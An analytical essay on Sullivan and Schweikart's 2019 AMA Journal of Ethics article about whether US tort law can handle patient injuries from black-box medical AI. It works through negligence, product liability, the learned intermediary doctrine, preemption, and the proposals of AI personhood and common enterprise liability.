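# Sullivan and Schweikart's 2019 article on whether tort law can handle injuries caused by medical AI

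## The article and the tort law it describes

*Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* (2019), by Hannah R. Sullivan and Scott J. Schweikart, is an article on medical liability law in the United States. It appeared in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, a free, peer-reviewed monthly of the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of physicians. It was the only piece under the heading "Health Law" in the February 2019 theme issue, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2019). It fills seven pages (E160–166 of volume 21, number 2), the last two of which contain only references, biographies and notices. The journal stopped publishing new work after December 2025 but keeps its archive free online, according to *From the Editor in Chief* (2025).

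Both authors worked for the AMA's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs, which maintains the association's code of medical ethics. Schweikart, a lawyer with a further degree in bioethics, was a senior research associate there and the legal editor of the AMA Journal of Ethics, which published the article. Sullivan, according to the biography that ran with the article, was a legal scholar for the council and a second-year law student at DePaul University. A note credits the two with equal contributions. Despite these ties to the AMA, the article is not AMA policy. It carries a notice that its views are the authors' and not necessarily the association's, and the journal is editorially independent of the AMA, its publisher.

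Sullivan and Schweikart ask whether tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim damages, can handle injuries that involve black-box AI. Users of a black-box system, and often its developers, cannot explain how it gets from input to output. Their example is a system that helps read mammograms and harms a patient by suggesting a wrong diagnosis. They conclude that current doctrine is insufficient and set out three remedies. AI personhood would treat the system as a legal person that patients can sue and that must carry insurance. Common enterprise liability would make everyone involved in using and implementing the system share the cost, without a finding of fault. A modified standard of care would require hospitals and clinicians to evaluate black-box algorithms and validate their results.

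Sullivan and Schweikart took these ideas from earlier work. Their article synthesizes 22 references, and its legal argument relies on a handful of scholars. David Vladeck, Matthew Scherer, Yavar Bathaee and Mark Chinen wrote about AI and autonomous machines in general. Jessica Allain, Nicholson Price, and Jason Chung with Amanda Zink wrote about medicine, and all of them except Price used IBM's Watson as their test case. Sullivan and Schweikart report no new data and discuss no court case about AI. The two decisions in their reference list date from 1948 and 1996. Their one statistic, that 86% of health care providers, technology vendors and life science companies use some form of AI, comes from an industry survey by Tata Consultancy Services. The article's value therefore depends on how well they describe the existing law and reason from it.

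### Negligence and the standard of care

The doctrines are easier to understand through an injury that doesn't involve AI. An infusion pump delivers fluids, often drugs, into a patient's body at a rate that a trained user types in. From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with these pumps. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) describes a fault called "key bounce", in which a pump's software occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two. Suppose a nurse types in 10 milliliters an hour of a strong painkiller, the pump registers 100, nobody notices, and the patient stops breathing and suffers brain damage. Whom can the patient sue?

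The nearest candidates are the people at the bedside, and the claim against them is negligence: conduct that falls below the care the law requires and causes harm. Medical malpractice is negligence by a health professional. Sullivan and Schweikart give the general definition without breaking it into its parts. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, an article he wrote alone, takes the usual four elements from an introduction to malpractice law by B. Sonny Bal. Applied to the pump, they work like this:

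1. *Duty.* The professional owed the patient care. A nurse who is treating the patient plainly did; a nurse on another ward did not.
2. *Breach.* The professional fell short of the standard of care, for instance by starting the pump without checking the rate on the screen.
3. *Causation.* The breach led to the injury. If the screen showed 10 while the motor ran at 100, checking it would have changed nothing, and the claim fails here even against a careless nurse.
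4. *Damage.* The patient suffered a loss that a court can redress. If a colleague caught the error in the first minute and no harm followed, there is nothing to claim.

The patient has to prove all four. Causation also requires what lawyers call proximate cause, meaning that the harm must be of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. An overdose from a wrongly set pump easily meets this requirement.

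Most of the medical argument concerns breach. A court compares the physician with a reasonable physician with the same knowledge, skill and expertise in similar circumstances. Judges and jurors do not know what such a physician would do, so each side calls qualified physicians to tell them. These experts can draw on clinical literature, FDA statements, research findings and the practice guidelines of medical societies, which Sullivan and Schweikart describe as a ready-made standard. They add that custom is "largely dispositive", so a physician who did what colleagues ordinarily do will usually win.

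That was a fair summary of the tradition, though custom was never decisive everywhere. In *Helling v. Carey*, an ophthalmologist had not tested a patient for glaucoma, and she had lost her eyesight. The defense argued that testing was not standard for patients under 40 because the disease was so rare at that age. The Washington Supreme Court overturned a verdict for the physician, according to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*.

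The law has since moved further in that direction. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose "Restatements" summarize the common law for the courts. In May 2024 its members approved the first Restatement volume devoted to malpractice, as the institute announced in *Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved* (2024). Section 5 keeps the reasonable physician as the benchmark but lets customary practice inform the standard without determining it, according to *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a UNLV note for health law students. Juries can in some cases find that a customary practice was not good enough, which *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, a *JAMA* article, describes as a shift away from strict reliance on custom. A Restatement binds no court until that court adopts it, so the law will vary by state for years. The change matters for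 new technology because there may be no custom to consult. Sullivan and Schweikart observe that new technology can leave physicians unsure what the current standard is.

### The hospital

A nurse rarely has the money to pay for a lifetime of care, so the patient will also seek compensation from the hospital, which can be liable in two ways.

Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for the negligence of employees who act within the scope of their employment. If the nurse was negligent in starting the pump unchecked, the hospital pays, even if it chose and trained its staff well. If the nurse did everything right and only the pump malfunctioned, the hospital is not vicariously liable. The rule also covers only employees, and many physicians who treat hospital patients are independent contractors. Courts often hold hospitals liable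 for these physicians anyway when a patient reasonably believed that the physician worked for the hospital, but that is a separate doctrine, and Sullivan and Schweikart deal only with employees.

The hospital itself can also be negligent, by failing to take due care in hiring, training or supervising staff or in maintaining its equipment. The nurse's conduct may not matter if, for example, the manufacturer had recalled the pump and no one in the engineering department read the notice, or if the hospital had no procedure for checking pumps. In the second case, the patient's expert would tell the jury that the FDA's *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies for Clinical and Biomedical Engineers* advises every facility that uses the pumps to have safety policies.

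### The manufacturer

The remaining defendant is the company that made the pump. Under product liability law, manufacturers and sellers are liable for harm from a defective product. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement volume on the subject recognizes three kinds of defect. In a manufacturing defect, the individual item departs from its intended design, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open torts textbook. An example is a pump that left the factory with a cracked latch. Key bounce is a design defect, because every pump with that software behaves as its designers built it to. If the company knew of the fault and told nobody, the pump is also defective because it lacked an adequate warning.

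A patient claiming a manufacturing defect need not show that anyone at the factory was careless. This is strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, and it is the main attraction of a product claim. Design claims over prescription drugs and devices are much harder to win. Under the rule that Sullivan and Schweikart quote, such a product is defective in design only if its foreseeable risks so outweigh its benefits that reasonable providers would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Federal law also blocks some state-law suits over the design or manufacture of FDA-regulated devices, a limit that the 2019 article omits but Schweikart notes in his 2021 article.

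The maker of an ordinary consumer product must warn the person who uses it, but under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. The reasoning is that the physician can weigh the risks and benefits for this patient, and the patient usually cannot. If the pump company told the hospital's physicians about key bounce and they did not tell the patient, the patient has a claim against the physicians but no failure-to-warn claim against the company.

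Sullivan and Schweikart describe the doctrine correctly up to this point, but they also repeat Allain's statement that it "prevents plaintiffs from suing medical device manufacturers directly". Read literally, that is wrong. The doctrine concerns only warnings, so it doesn't bar a claim over a cracked latch, and it protects a manufacturer from a claim about warnings only if the manufacturer gave an adequate one. This was settled law well before 2019, and a later case illustrates it. Michelle Himes underwent electroconvulsive therapy 26 times and sued the maker of the device, alleging that it had never warned her physician of permanent memory loss and brain damage. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) wrote for the California Supreme Court that the doctrine does not make manufacturers immune from their general duty of care to patients. If the physician did not receive an adequate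 warning, the patient can sue the manufacturer in negligence or strict liability.

Himes had difficulty proving causation because her physician would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The court held that she could still succeed by showing that the physician would have passed the stronger warning on to her and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. She would also have to prove that the device caused her injury. The doctrine therefore adds steps to a patient's claim against the manufacturer but does not bar it.

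The patient with the faulty pump can sue the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer in one lawsuit. The court will determine who did what from evidence such as the pump's log and an engineer's test of the keypad, and the parties will argue over an error that everyone in the courtroom can understand.

### Black-box AI

Sullivan and Schweikart use a system that classifies brain tumors to explain what is different about AI. The system is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, weights them, adds them up and passes on a result. In training, the developers feed the network a large set of brain scans, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known diagnoses as closely as possible. The trained network can then output a tumor type for a new MRI scan, but it gives no reasons. People can't simply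 read the reasons off the weights, because what the network has learned is spread across thousands of units in dozens or hundreds of layers. They call the mechanisms behind such recommendations "unknown and currently undiscoverable".

Secrecy is a different problem, because if a company refuses to show its code to a patient's lawyers, a court can order it to. Price, who coined the phrase "black-box medicine", stressed that these systems are opaque to everyone because of how developers build them, not because somebody is hiding their workings. The lawyers could get the tumor classifier's weights through a court order, but they would learn very little from them. With key bounce, by contrast, an engineer can find the faulty instruction and correct it.

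Sullivan and Schweikart add that such a network can keep learning and change how it reaches decisions as it receives more data, again with no explanation of what has changed. They think this makes the system more autonomous and harder to understand, even for its original programmers.

Some writers were less troubled by the opacity. The investor Vijay Pande, whose essay the article cites, argued that human experts cannot fully explain their judgments either. In the same issue of the journal, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson argued that a patient has little reason to care how a program finds cancer cells if it finds them more reliably than a pathologist does. That is a good answer for a patient deciding whether to trust the system, but it helps less after the system has failed, because a patient claiming malpractice has to identify what somebody did wrong in that case.

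## Why the authors find current tort law insufficient

Sullivan and Schweikart describe their mammogram example in one sentence and do not return to it when they argue that current law is insufficient, but it is a good test of that argument. Suppose a black-box system rates a woman's mammogram as low risk, the radiologist agrees and reports it as normal, and fourteen months later another scan shows a tumor that has spread. She sues the radiologist, the hospital that employs the radiologist, and the company that sells the software.

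Sullivan and Schweikart give three reasons why the patient would struggle under current tort law. Developers cannot foresee what a black-box system will do, people lose control over it as it becomes more autonomous, and so many parties help to build it that the responsible one is hard to find. These reasons don't distinguish between three problems she would face: finding someone to sue, proving that the defendant did something wrong, and proving that the wrong caused her injury. The system's opacity makes fault and causation harder to prove against the company, but it has little to do with finding a defendant and often doesn't matter in a claim against the radiologist.

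### The radiologist and the hospital

The claim against the radiologist is ordinary malpractice. The mammogram is still on file, so other radiologists can read it and tell the jury whether a competent colleague would have seen the tumor. If a competent colleague would have, the radiologist breached the standard of care, regardless of why the software also missed it.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, reach a similar result for treatment decisions. They work through eight cases in which an AI system recommends a standard or a nonstandard migraine drug, rightly or wrongly, and the physician follows or rejects the advice. A physician who prescribes the standard drug is usually safe from liability, whatever the AI recommended, but one who prescribes the nonstandard drug and harms the patient is likely to be liable, even if the AI recommended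 it. They base these predictions on general malpractice law because no court had ruled on such a case. Jurors might be more lenient. When Kevin Tobia and colleagues put such cases to 2,000 laypeople, most thought physicians should not be liable for following an AI's nonstandard advice.

Opacity matters more if the tumor was too faint for a competent radiologist to see. The radiologist then has only the software's rating, with no explanation to evaluate. Price, Gerke and Cohen doubt that courts would expect physicians to defer blindly to AI, but they leave open whether a physician must look into how the developer validated the system. The patient may well lose this claim, but she would also have lost it before AI, because a radiologist who misses what any competent colleague would miss is not negligent.

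She must also prove that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome. Cancer specialists argue about this in any case of delayed diagnosis, and the answer depends on the tumor rather than the software.

If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital is vicariously liable as the employer. Sullivan and Schweikart think autonomous AI undermines this kind of liability. They quote Mark Chinen's view that the more autonomy machines achieve, the "more tenuous" it becomes to attribute their behavior to human beings, and they conclude that legal standards based on agency, control and foreseeability "collapse". In their example, though, the system only assists, and a radiologist still decides what to report.

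The argument about vicarious liability is stronger if the hospital lets the software clear mammograms on its own, because there may then be no negligent employee. Schweikart, writing alone in 2021, confined it to AI that a court deems fully autonomous or under its designers' control. Price, Gerke and Cohen reply that a patient might still rely on apparent authority, which doesn't depend on control. That doctrine covers independent physicians who seem to work for the hospital.

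The hospital also has its own duties. A patient could argue that choosing an AI system is like hiring a physician, and that the hospital should have checked the system's certification and record of errors. The extent of such a duty is uncertain even for simpler products. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable and left open whether it had a duty to investigate the implants' safety. The court worried that hospitals would duplicate the FDA's work with far less data.

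### Foreseeability and the number of developers

Drawing on Matthew Scherer, Sullivan and Schweikart question whether a court can hold a company liable for injuries caused by its AI system if the designers cannot foresee how the system will act. If a court cannot, injured patients have fewer ways to recover damages.

One of Scherer's examples was C-Path, a program that learned to predict breast cancer survival from tissue images. The tissue around a tumor turned out to predict survival better than the cancer cells themselves, which surprised pathologists. But proximate cause requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, and anyone could foresee that a program for judging breast cancer would misjudge some cases, even if nobody foresaw which tissue it would rely on. The argument from unforeseeability is stronger when a system causes a kind of harm that nobody had associated with it. Lior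 (2024), in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, accepts that opacity makes harm harder to foresee but thinks existing doctrines are flexible enough to handle it.

The argument about many developers also comes from Scherer, who thought it might be unfair to blame the designer of a component who worked far from the finished system and long before its completion. That concern is about fairness to the designer, and the patient can still sue the company that sold the finished product. Makers of cars and infusion pumps have many suppliers too. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, suggest that courts might treat someone who wrote part of the code or chose the training data as the manufacturer of a component. Such a manufacturer is liable if its own part is defective, but can escape liability for a design defect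 if it followed the main manufacturer's specifications and had no reason to know of the defect.

Finding the right defendant gets harder when a hospital retrains the software on its own patients' data, because the hospital and the company that made it can blame each other. Contracts and version records can help settle that dispute. Some companies avoid the dispute by accepting responsibility in advance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes.

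### What opacity makes hard to prove

The patient's main difficulty is showing what the company did wrong and that this led to her missed tumor. An expert can find some faults without understanding the model's weights. Price, Gerke and Cohen imagine a system that recommends the wrong drug dose for a Black patient with cancer because its developer trained it mainly on data from White patients. An expert can discover this from the training records and the system's error rates in different groups. Similarly, an expert could test the mammogram software on thousands of images and find that it performs badly on dense breasts.

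It is harder to show that this fault harmed a particular patient. Suppose the software misses 20 of every 100 cancers in women with dense breasts, and would still have missed 12 of those 20 if the company had used better training data. The poor data caused 8 of the 20 misses, or 40%. A patient has to show that the company's fault more likely than not caused her injury, so all 20 women lose if they have only these statistics, even though the company's carelessness harmed 8 of them. If better data would have prevented 12 of the misses, or 60%, all 20 could win.

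An engineer might trace each error in a conventional program and so distinguish the women's cases. If the program is a black box, the best substitute is to run each woman's stored mammogram through a better-trained system, if one exists, and see whether it finds the tumor.

Courts already have ways to help people who cannot prove exactly what went wrong. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the accident. Duffourc and Gerke list the usual conditions for claims against a health care provider: the provider had exclusive control of what caused the injury, such injuries don't typically happen without negligence, the patient wasn't at fault, and the provider is better placed to explain the accident. Product liability law similarly allows an inference of a defect when the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from one.

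Neither rule fits the mammogram well, because careful radiologists and good software both miss cancers. David Vladeck, another of the article's main sources, thought an "otherwise inexplicable failure" would probably not qualify under the product rule, according to *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022).

Patients have had similar trouble with machines that are not black boxes. Roland Mracek sued the maker of the da Vinci system, a robot that surgeons operate from a console, after it displayed error messages and stopped working during his prostate surgery. The trial court barred his expert, a physician experienced in robotic surgery, from testifying because the physician lacked technical knowledge of the system. Mracek lost, and an appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2010.

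Duffourc and Gerke nonetheless support a narrower version of the article's conclusion. They find that patients can face a liability gap when the AI worked as designed and its manufacturer complied with safety regulations. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes closing part of the gap for general-purpose models by extending product liability's malfunction rule to negligence law. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, are more confident that conventional tort principles can handle many of these problems with little change.

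The size of the gap also depends on how opaque the systems are. Yavar Bathaee, whom Sullivan and Schweikart cite for the view that legal doctrines built around human conduct may fail for AI, distinguished "strong" black boxes from "weak" ones, which experts can probe for a rough ranking of the factors that influenced an output. Interpretability research has since gone further. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a language model got from a patient's symptoms to a suspected diagnosis, although their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A model's reasoning is therefore no longer wholly "undiscoverable", but an expert often still could not tell a jury why a system misread a particular mammogram.

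### The learned intermediary doctrine

In a separate argument about product liability, Sullivan and Schweikart write that a patient "cannot sue a manufacturer directly" because of the learned intermediary doctrine. They take this premise from an overstatement by Jessica Allain, who had written one paragraph earlier that manufacturers of medical devices can be liable in product liability actions. The two decisions she cited for the overstatement, *Ehlis v. Shire Richwood* and *Vitanza v. Upjohn*, both concerned warnings about prescription drugs.

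The doctrine doesn't protect a manufacturer that fails to warn the physician, as the *Himes* decision confirmed. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts had already described such a manufacturer as "directly liable to the patient", quoting an Oregon decision.

Patients do sue device makers directly. In *Carroll v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (2016), a federal court in West Virginia dismissed a patient's manufacturing and warranty claims but let the design and warning claims continue. Charlotte Salinero sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over a pelvic mesh implant, alleging defects in design, manufacture and warning. The learned intermediary doctrine defeated her warning claim, according to *Salinero v. Johnson & Johnson et al* (2022), a case summary from the Food and Drug Law Institute. Renaming such a claim may not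 help, because in Texas the doctrine applies to any claim that depends on a drug maker's failure to warn.

*MacDonald* itself created an exception. Carole MacDonald had taken Ortho's birth control pills for about three years when a stroke destroyed roughly a fifth of her brain tissue. Ortho's leaflet mentioned fatal blood clots and damage to the brain but did not use the word "stroke". The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned her gynecologist but not her, and the court upheld the verdict in her favor. It reasoned that healthy women choose the pill themselves and see the prescribing physician only about once a year, so the manufacturer must warn them directly. Most courts have declined to follow the decision. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, the New Jersey Supreme Court made another exception for drugs that companies advertise directly to consumers, but Texas has rejected that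 exception.

A woman having a mammogram doesn't choose the software, so neither exception fits her closely. But the Massachusetts court also relied on the physician's "relatively passive role", and that reasoning could apply to AI. Zach Harned and colleagues argued in 2019 that a physician who merely passes on a system's reading of a scan plays a similar role. Nicholson Price had already asked in 2017 whether the doctrine should give way when physicians cannot fully understand the technology they use, so opacity may weaken the manufacturer's defense. Sullivan and Schweikart cite Price's article for other points but do not mention this question.

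*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) shows another limit of tort law. Fred Taylor suffered severe complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with the da Vinci robot, in the surgeon's first such operation without supervision. The manufacturer had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. A jury found that the manufacturer had adequately warned the surgeon. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the state's product liability statute also required the company to warn the hospital that bought the robot. The court reasoned that warning the surgeon did not fulfill this duty, since a physician is an intermediary only between the manufacturer and the patient.

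The decision rests on one state's statute, and Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called it an "unwarranted expansion" of the duty. Duffourc and Gerke still think it could apply to AI. For example, if the mammogram company told radiologists but not the hospital that its software performed badly on dense breasts, a Washington patient might have a claim.

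### Software as a medical device

Sullivan and Schweikart also write that only the hardware of an AI system would count as the "device" in a product liability claim. Their source, Allain, doesn't support this. Allain wrote that only Watson's hardware would qualify as a *product*, and discussed separately whether the FDA would regulate Watson as a medical device. Allain left that question open but thought Watson might fall into one of the two higher-risk classes.

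By the time the article appeared, the FDA was treating diagnostic software as a device. It had approved a computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998, and in April 2018 it authorized Digital Diagnostics' IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a physician interpreting the images. Congress had excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, but the exclusion doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. It doesn't cover black-box software either, because health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The mammogram system would have been a device on both grounds.

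Device status matters mainly because of preemption, the federal limit on state-law suits that the article omits. Allain discusses it at length. States may not impose safety requirements on a medical device that differ from the FDA's or add to them, and a successful tort claim can amount to such a requirement. The effect depends on how the device reached the market:

- *Premarket approval* is the strictest route. The manufacturer must provide scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter ruptured in a patient's coronary artery, and the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval barred state claims challenging the device's safety. Claims that the manufacturer violated the FDA's own rules can survive.
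- *510(k) clearance* requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker, the Supreme Court allowed the patient's claims because this process is concerned with equivalence, not safety.
- *De Novo classification* is for new devices of low to moderate risk. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it bars state claims.

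Unlike the learned intermediary doctrine, preemption can end a warning claim even if the manufacturer warned nobody adequately. In *Brooks v. Howmedica*, a federal appeals court dismissed a nurse's claim that the maker of a bone cement had not given adequate warnings. In early 2019, preemption protected the makers of older mammogram detection systems, which had premarket approval, but not the makers of newer AI systems, which the FDA had begun to clear through the 510(k) route in late 2018. Price, Gerke and Cohen found that almost all AI devices had 510(k) clearance and only three had premarket approval, so preemption doesn't protect most manufacturers of medical AI.

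### Software as a product

The article's argument is stronger if "device" means "product". Allain relied on a 2008 article by Seldon Childers, who found that judges had almost universally refused to apply strict product liability to software. Most courts were still reluctant to apply product liability to health care software in 2024, according to Price, Gerke and Cohen. They tended to see the software as a service that gives physicians information and leaves the decision to them. That reasoning is weaker for a system whose advice physicians cannot check. A patient who cannot bring a product claim may still sue the developer for negligence, but must then prove fault.

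American law remained unsettled in 2026. The best-known ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came from outside medicine. A mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the decision remains a preliminary ruling by one trial court.

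Tsalidis (2026) complains in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product*, a paper for the Future of Life Institute, that AI developers still argue state product liability law does not apply to them. A law firm's 2026 survey, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, found little case law on patients injured through AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first.

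The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product. Its 1985 Product Liability Directive applied to "movables". According to Duffourc and Gerke, most scholars took that term to include software only when it was part of a physical object. The new directive, adopted in 2024, expressly makes software a product, including AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a companion directive on fault-based liability for AI.

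The new directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, but the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it exists unless the company rebuts the presumption. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

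## The three remedies and what became of them

Under the new European directive, the woman with the missed tumor would still sue a company, but she would have less to prove. Under AI personhood, the first remedy Sullivan and Schweikart set out, she would sue the AI itself.

### AI personhood

If the law treated the mammogram system as a person, the patient could sue it for negligence, and its insurer would pay if she won. The hospitals and clinicians who use the system could help pay the premiums, so its developers would not bear the whole cost.

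The insurance idea comes from Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014), an essay about driverless cars. A state could require every such car to be insured before it is sold. The manufacturer, its suppliers and the buyer might share the cost, but the car would be the policyholder, and a "kill switch" could disable it if the insurance lapsed. The medical version comes from Allain's *From Jeopardy! to Jaundice* (2013), which would treat Watson as a quasi-juridical person. Benny Chan's *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* says that Allain combined personhood with shared liability. The AI, its owner and the physicians would form one enterprise, but only after a panel of experts had ruled out a hardware failure. Sullivan and Schweikart present personhood and shared liability as separate remedies.

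Personhood would be a large change. In 1984 a federal appeals court remarked, in a case about a defective pitching machine, that "robots cannot be sued". But the law already treats corporations as persons, and Vladeck saw no reason in principle why it could not do the same for autonomous machines. The proposal is most useful if a hospital lets software clear mammograms on its own and no employee has been careless. The patient could then sue a defendant with money without having to work out who controlled the system.

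She would still have to prove negligence, and Sullivan and Schweikart do not say what standard the system would have to meet. If a court compared the system with a reasonable radiologist, she could use the same expert evidence as in a claim against the radiologist. The misreading would be the breach, so she would not have to explain it or show that better training data would have prevented it. That would help her, but a court could make the same comparison in a suit against the company. If the tumor was too faint for a competent radiologist to see, personhood would not help her.

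It could even leave the patient with one fewer defendant. Sullivan and Schweikart write that the machine would become a "principal" instead of an agent, and that the law would treat it like any other physician. These arrangements differ because a hospital is vicariously liable for a negligent physician it employs but would not be liable for a machine that acts as its own principal. The patient's compensation would then depend on the limit of the machine's insurance policy.

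The German law professor Gerhard Wagner, whom Benny Chan quotes, also sees the money as the main problem. He argues that manufacturers and users end up bearing the cost of the premiums, whoever formally pays them, so the artificial person is "only a conduit". Jacob Turner, a lawyer who wrote a book on regulating AI, called personhood a "valuable firewall" between the machine and its makers, because it could keep developers from holding back useful products for fear of unforeseeable liability. But it would also separate injured patients from the companies that can pay them.

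In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and experts in AI and robotics objected in an open letter the next year. An expert group advising the Commission rejected personhood in 2019, some months after Sullivan and Schweikart's article appeared. It reasoned that the risks behind harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be attributed to people or to existing legal persons such as companies. Where they can't, it considered new laws directed at individuals "a better response than creating a new category of legal person". The group also warned that an electronic person would need its own funds to pay claims, which would in effect cap what victims could recover.

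Idaho ruled out AI personhood by statute in 2022, and a 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognizing it. Tsalidis also opposes personhood. Treating AI as a product instead would keep claims directed at the company that sold it.

### Common enterprise liability

Sullivan and Schweikart credit Vladeck with their second remedy, under which "all groups involved in the use and implementation" of an AI system share responsibility for an injury. Vladeck's proposal was narrower: he had in mind the companies that design and manufacture a driverless car. The equivalent for a mammogram system would be the software company and its suppliers. Sullivan and Schweikart add the hospital and the radiologist, whose roles are closer to the car owner's.

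Vladeck also meant the rule as a last resort. If an accident results from a human error in design, manufacture or instructions, he would apply ordinary product liability, even to a fully autonomous machine. Shared liability would apply only when it is impossible to determine fault. In those cases, existing law would probably leave the manufacturer to pay the full cost, because it could not recover money from anyone else without showing what went wrong. Vladeck thought it might be fairer to spread the cost, and called his proposal "court-compelled insurance". Sullivan and Schweikart's version does not require anyone to investigate whether there was a fault.

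The doctrine comes from consumer protection. In *FTC v. Tax Club, Inc.* (2014), a federal court in New York heard a case against interrelated companies that sold products and services for starting small businesses. Customers had complained of deceptive marketing. The defendants objected that the complaint lumped them together without specifying what each had done. As Sundholm explains in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, the court recognized an exception for companies in a common enterprise, each of which can be liable for what the others did. Courts decide whether such an enterprise exists by asking whether the companies share control, staff, offices, advertising or money. Another federal court had already applied the doctrine in *Delaware Watch Co. v. FTC* (1964), to people who ran one business through "a maze of interrelated companies".

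A hospital and a software company would fail most of these tests, since they normally have separate owners, offices and accounts and bargain with each other over price. Vladeck's version requires only that the parties work toward a common aim. It also applies when nobody can show that anyone did anything wrong, whereas *Tax Club* concerned who was liable for an alleged deception. *Tax Club* is therefore a precedent for making each member of a group liable for the whole award, but a weak one for including a radiologist who made no mistake.

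Benny Chan developed the idea for medicine in 2022, proposing strict liability for a common enterprise of physicians, hospitals and the manufacturers of clinical AI. Manufacturers belong in it because they can make their software more tolerant of faults. Hospitals belong because they can train staff, double-check results and collect reports of errors without punishing the people who report them. Physicians belong because they benefit from using AI, as the other two do.

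The advantage for the patient is clearest when one party cannot pay. Suppose a court awards her $3 million and assigns 50% to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to a radiologist who works independently. The developer is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole award from the hospital, which can then recover the radiologist's share but not the developer's. A court might also split the developer's share between the hospital and the radiologist in proportion to their own shares. If each party owed only its own share, she would lose half the award.

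| Final cost in the illustration | Developer | Hospital | Radiologist | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | $3 million |
| Developer insolvent, hospital absorbs its share | $0 | $2.4 million | $0.6 million | $3 million |
| Developer insolvent, others divide its share | $0 | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| Developer insolvent, each owes only its own share | $0 | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |

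There is a realistic risk that a developer will be unable to pay. Technology companies typically carry insurance against financial losses that excludes bodily injury, and when Benny Chan wrote, few insurers were willing to add that coverage. A hospital in the situation shown in the second row of the table would have good reason to check a developer's insurance before buying its software.

The percentages are harder to justify, because a court has no obvious basis for assigning 50% to the developer if nobody can tell what went wrong. Sundholm would require a proportional division anyway, because a powerful hospital system could otherwise push most of the cost onto physicians or small developers. The parties could agree on shares when they negotiate the purchase, and judges could reject an unfair split. He also suggests a panel of experts but concedes that it would struggle for the same reasons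 fault is hard to determine.

A simpler rule would make the hospital pay for every injury. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute favored making institutions liable, and the Clinton administration's health reform task force included a version in 1993. Physicians feared that hospitals would micromanage them and settle claims without consulting them. One representative of physician groups saw the plan as an attack on physicians' "constitutional right to be sued". Sundholm rejects hospital-only liability partly because hospitals know too little about how developers train and test their systems. He also doubts that his own framework will become law soon.

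### Whether fault should matter

Sundholm also departs from Vladeck by requiring a kind of fault. He imagines DLeye, a tool that identifies eye disease correctly 90% of the time, while reasonably competent clinicians do so 70% of the time. If these figures are the share of diseased patients whose disease is caught, clinicians would miss 300 of every 1,000 such patients and DLeye would miss 100. Most of the 300 would have no malpractice claim, because a competent clinician can miss the disease without being negligent. Under a rule that ignores fault, all of the 100 patients DLeye missed could have a claim if the delay harmed them. A hospital that switched to DLeye could therefore face more claims despite missing fewer cases.

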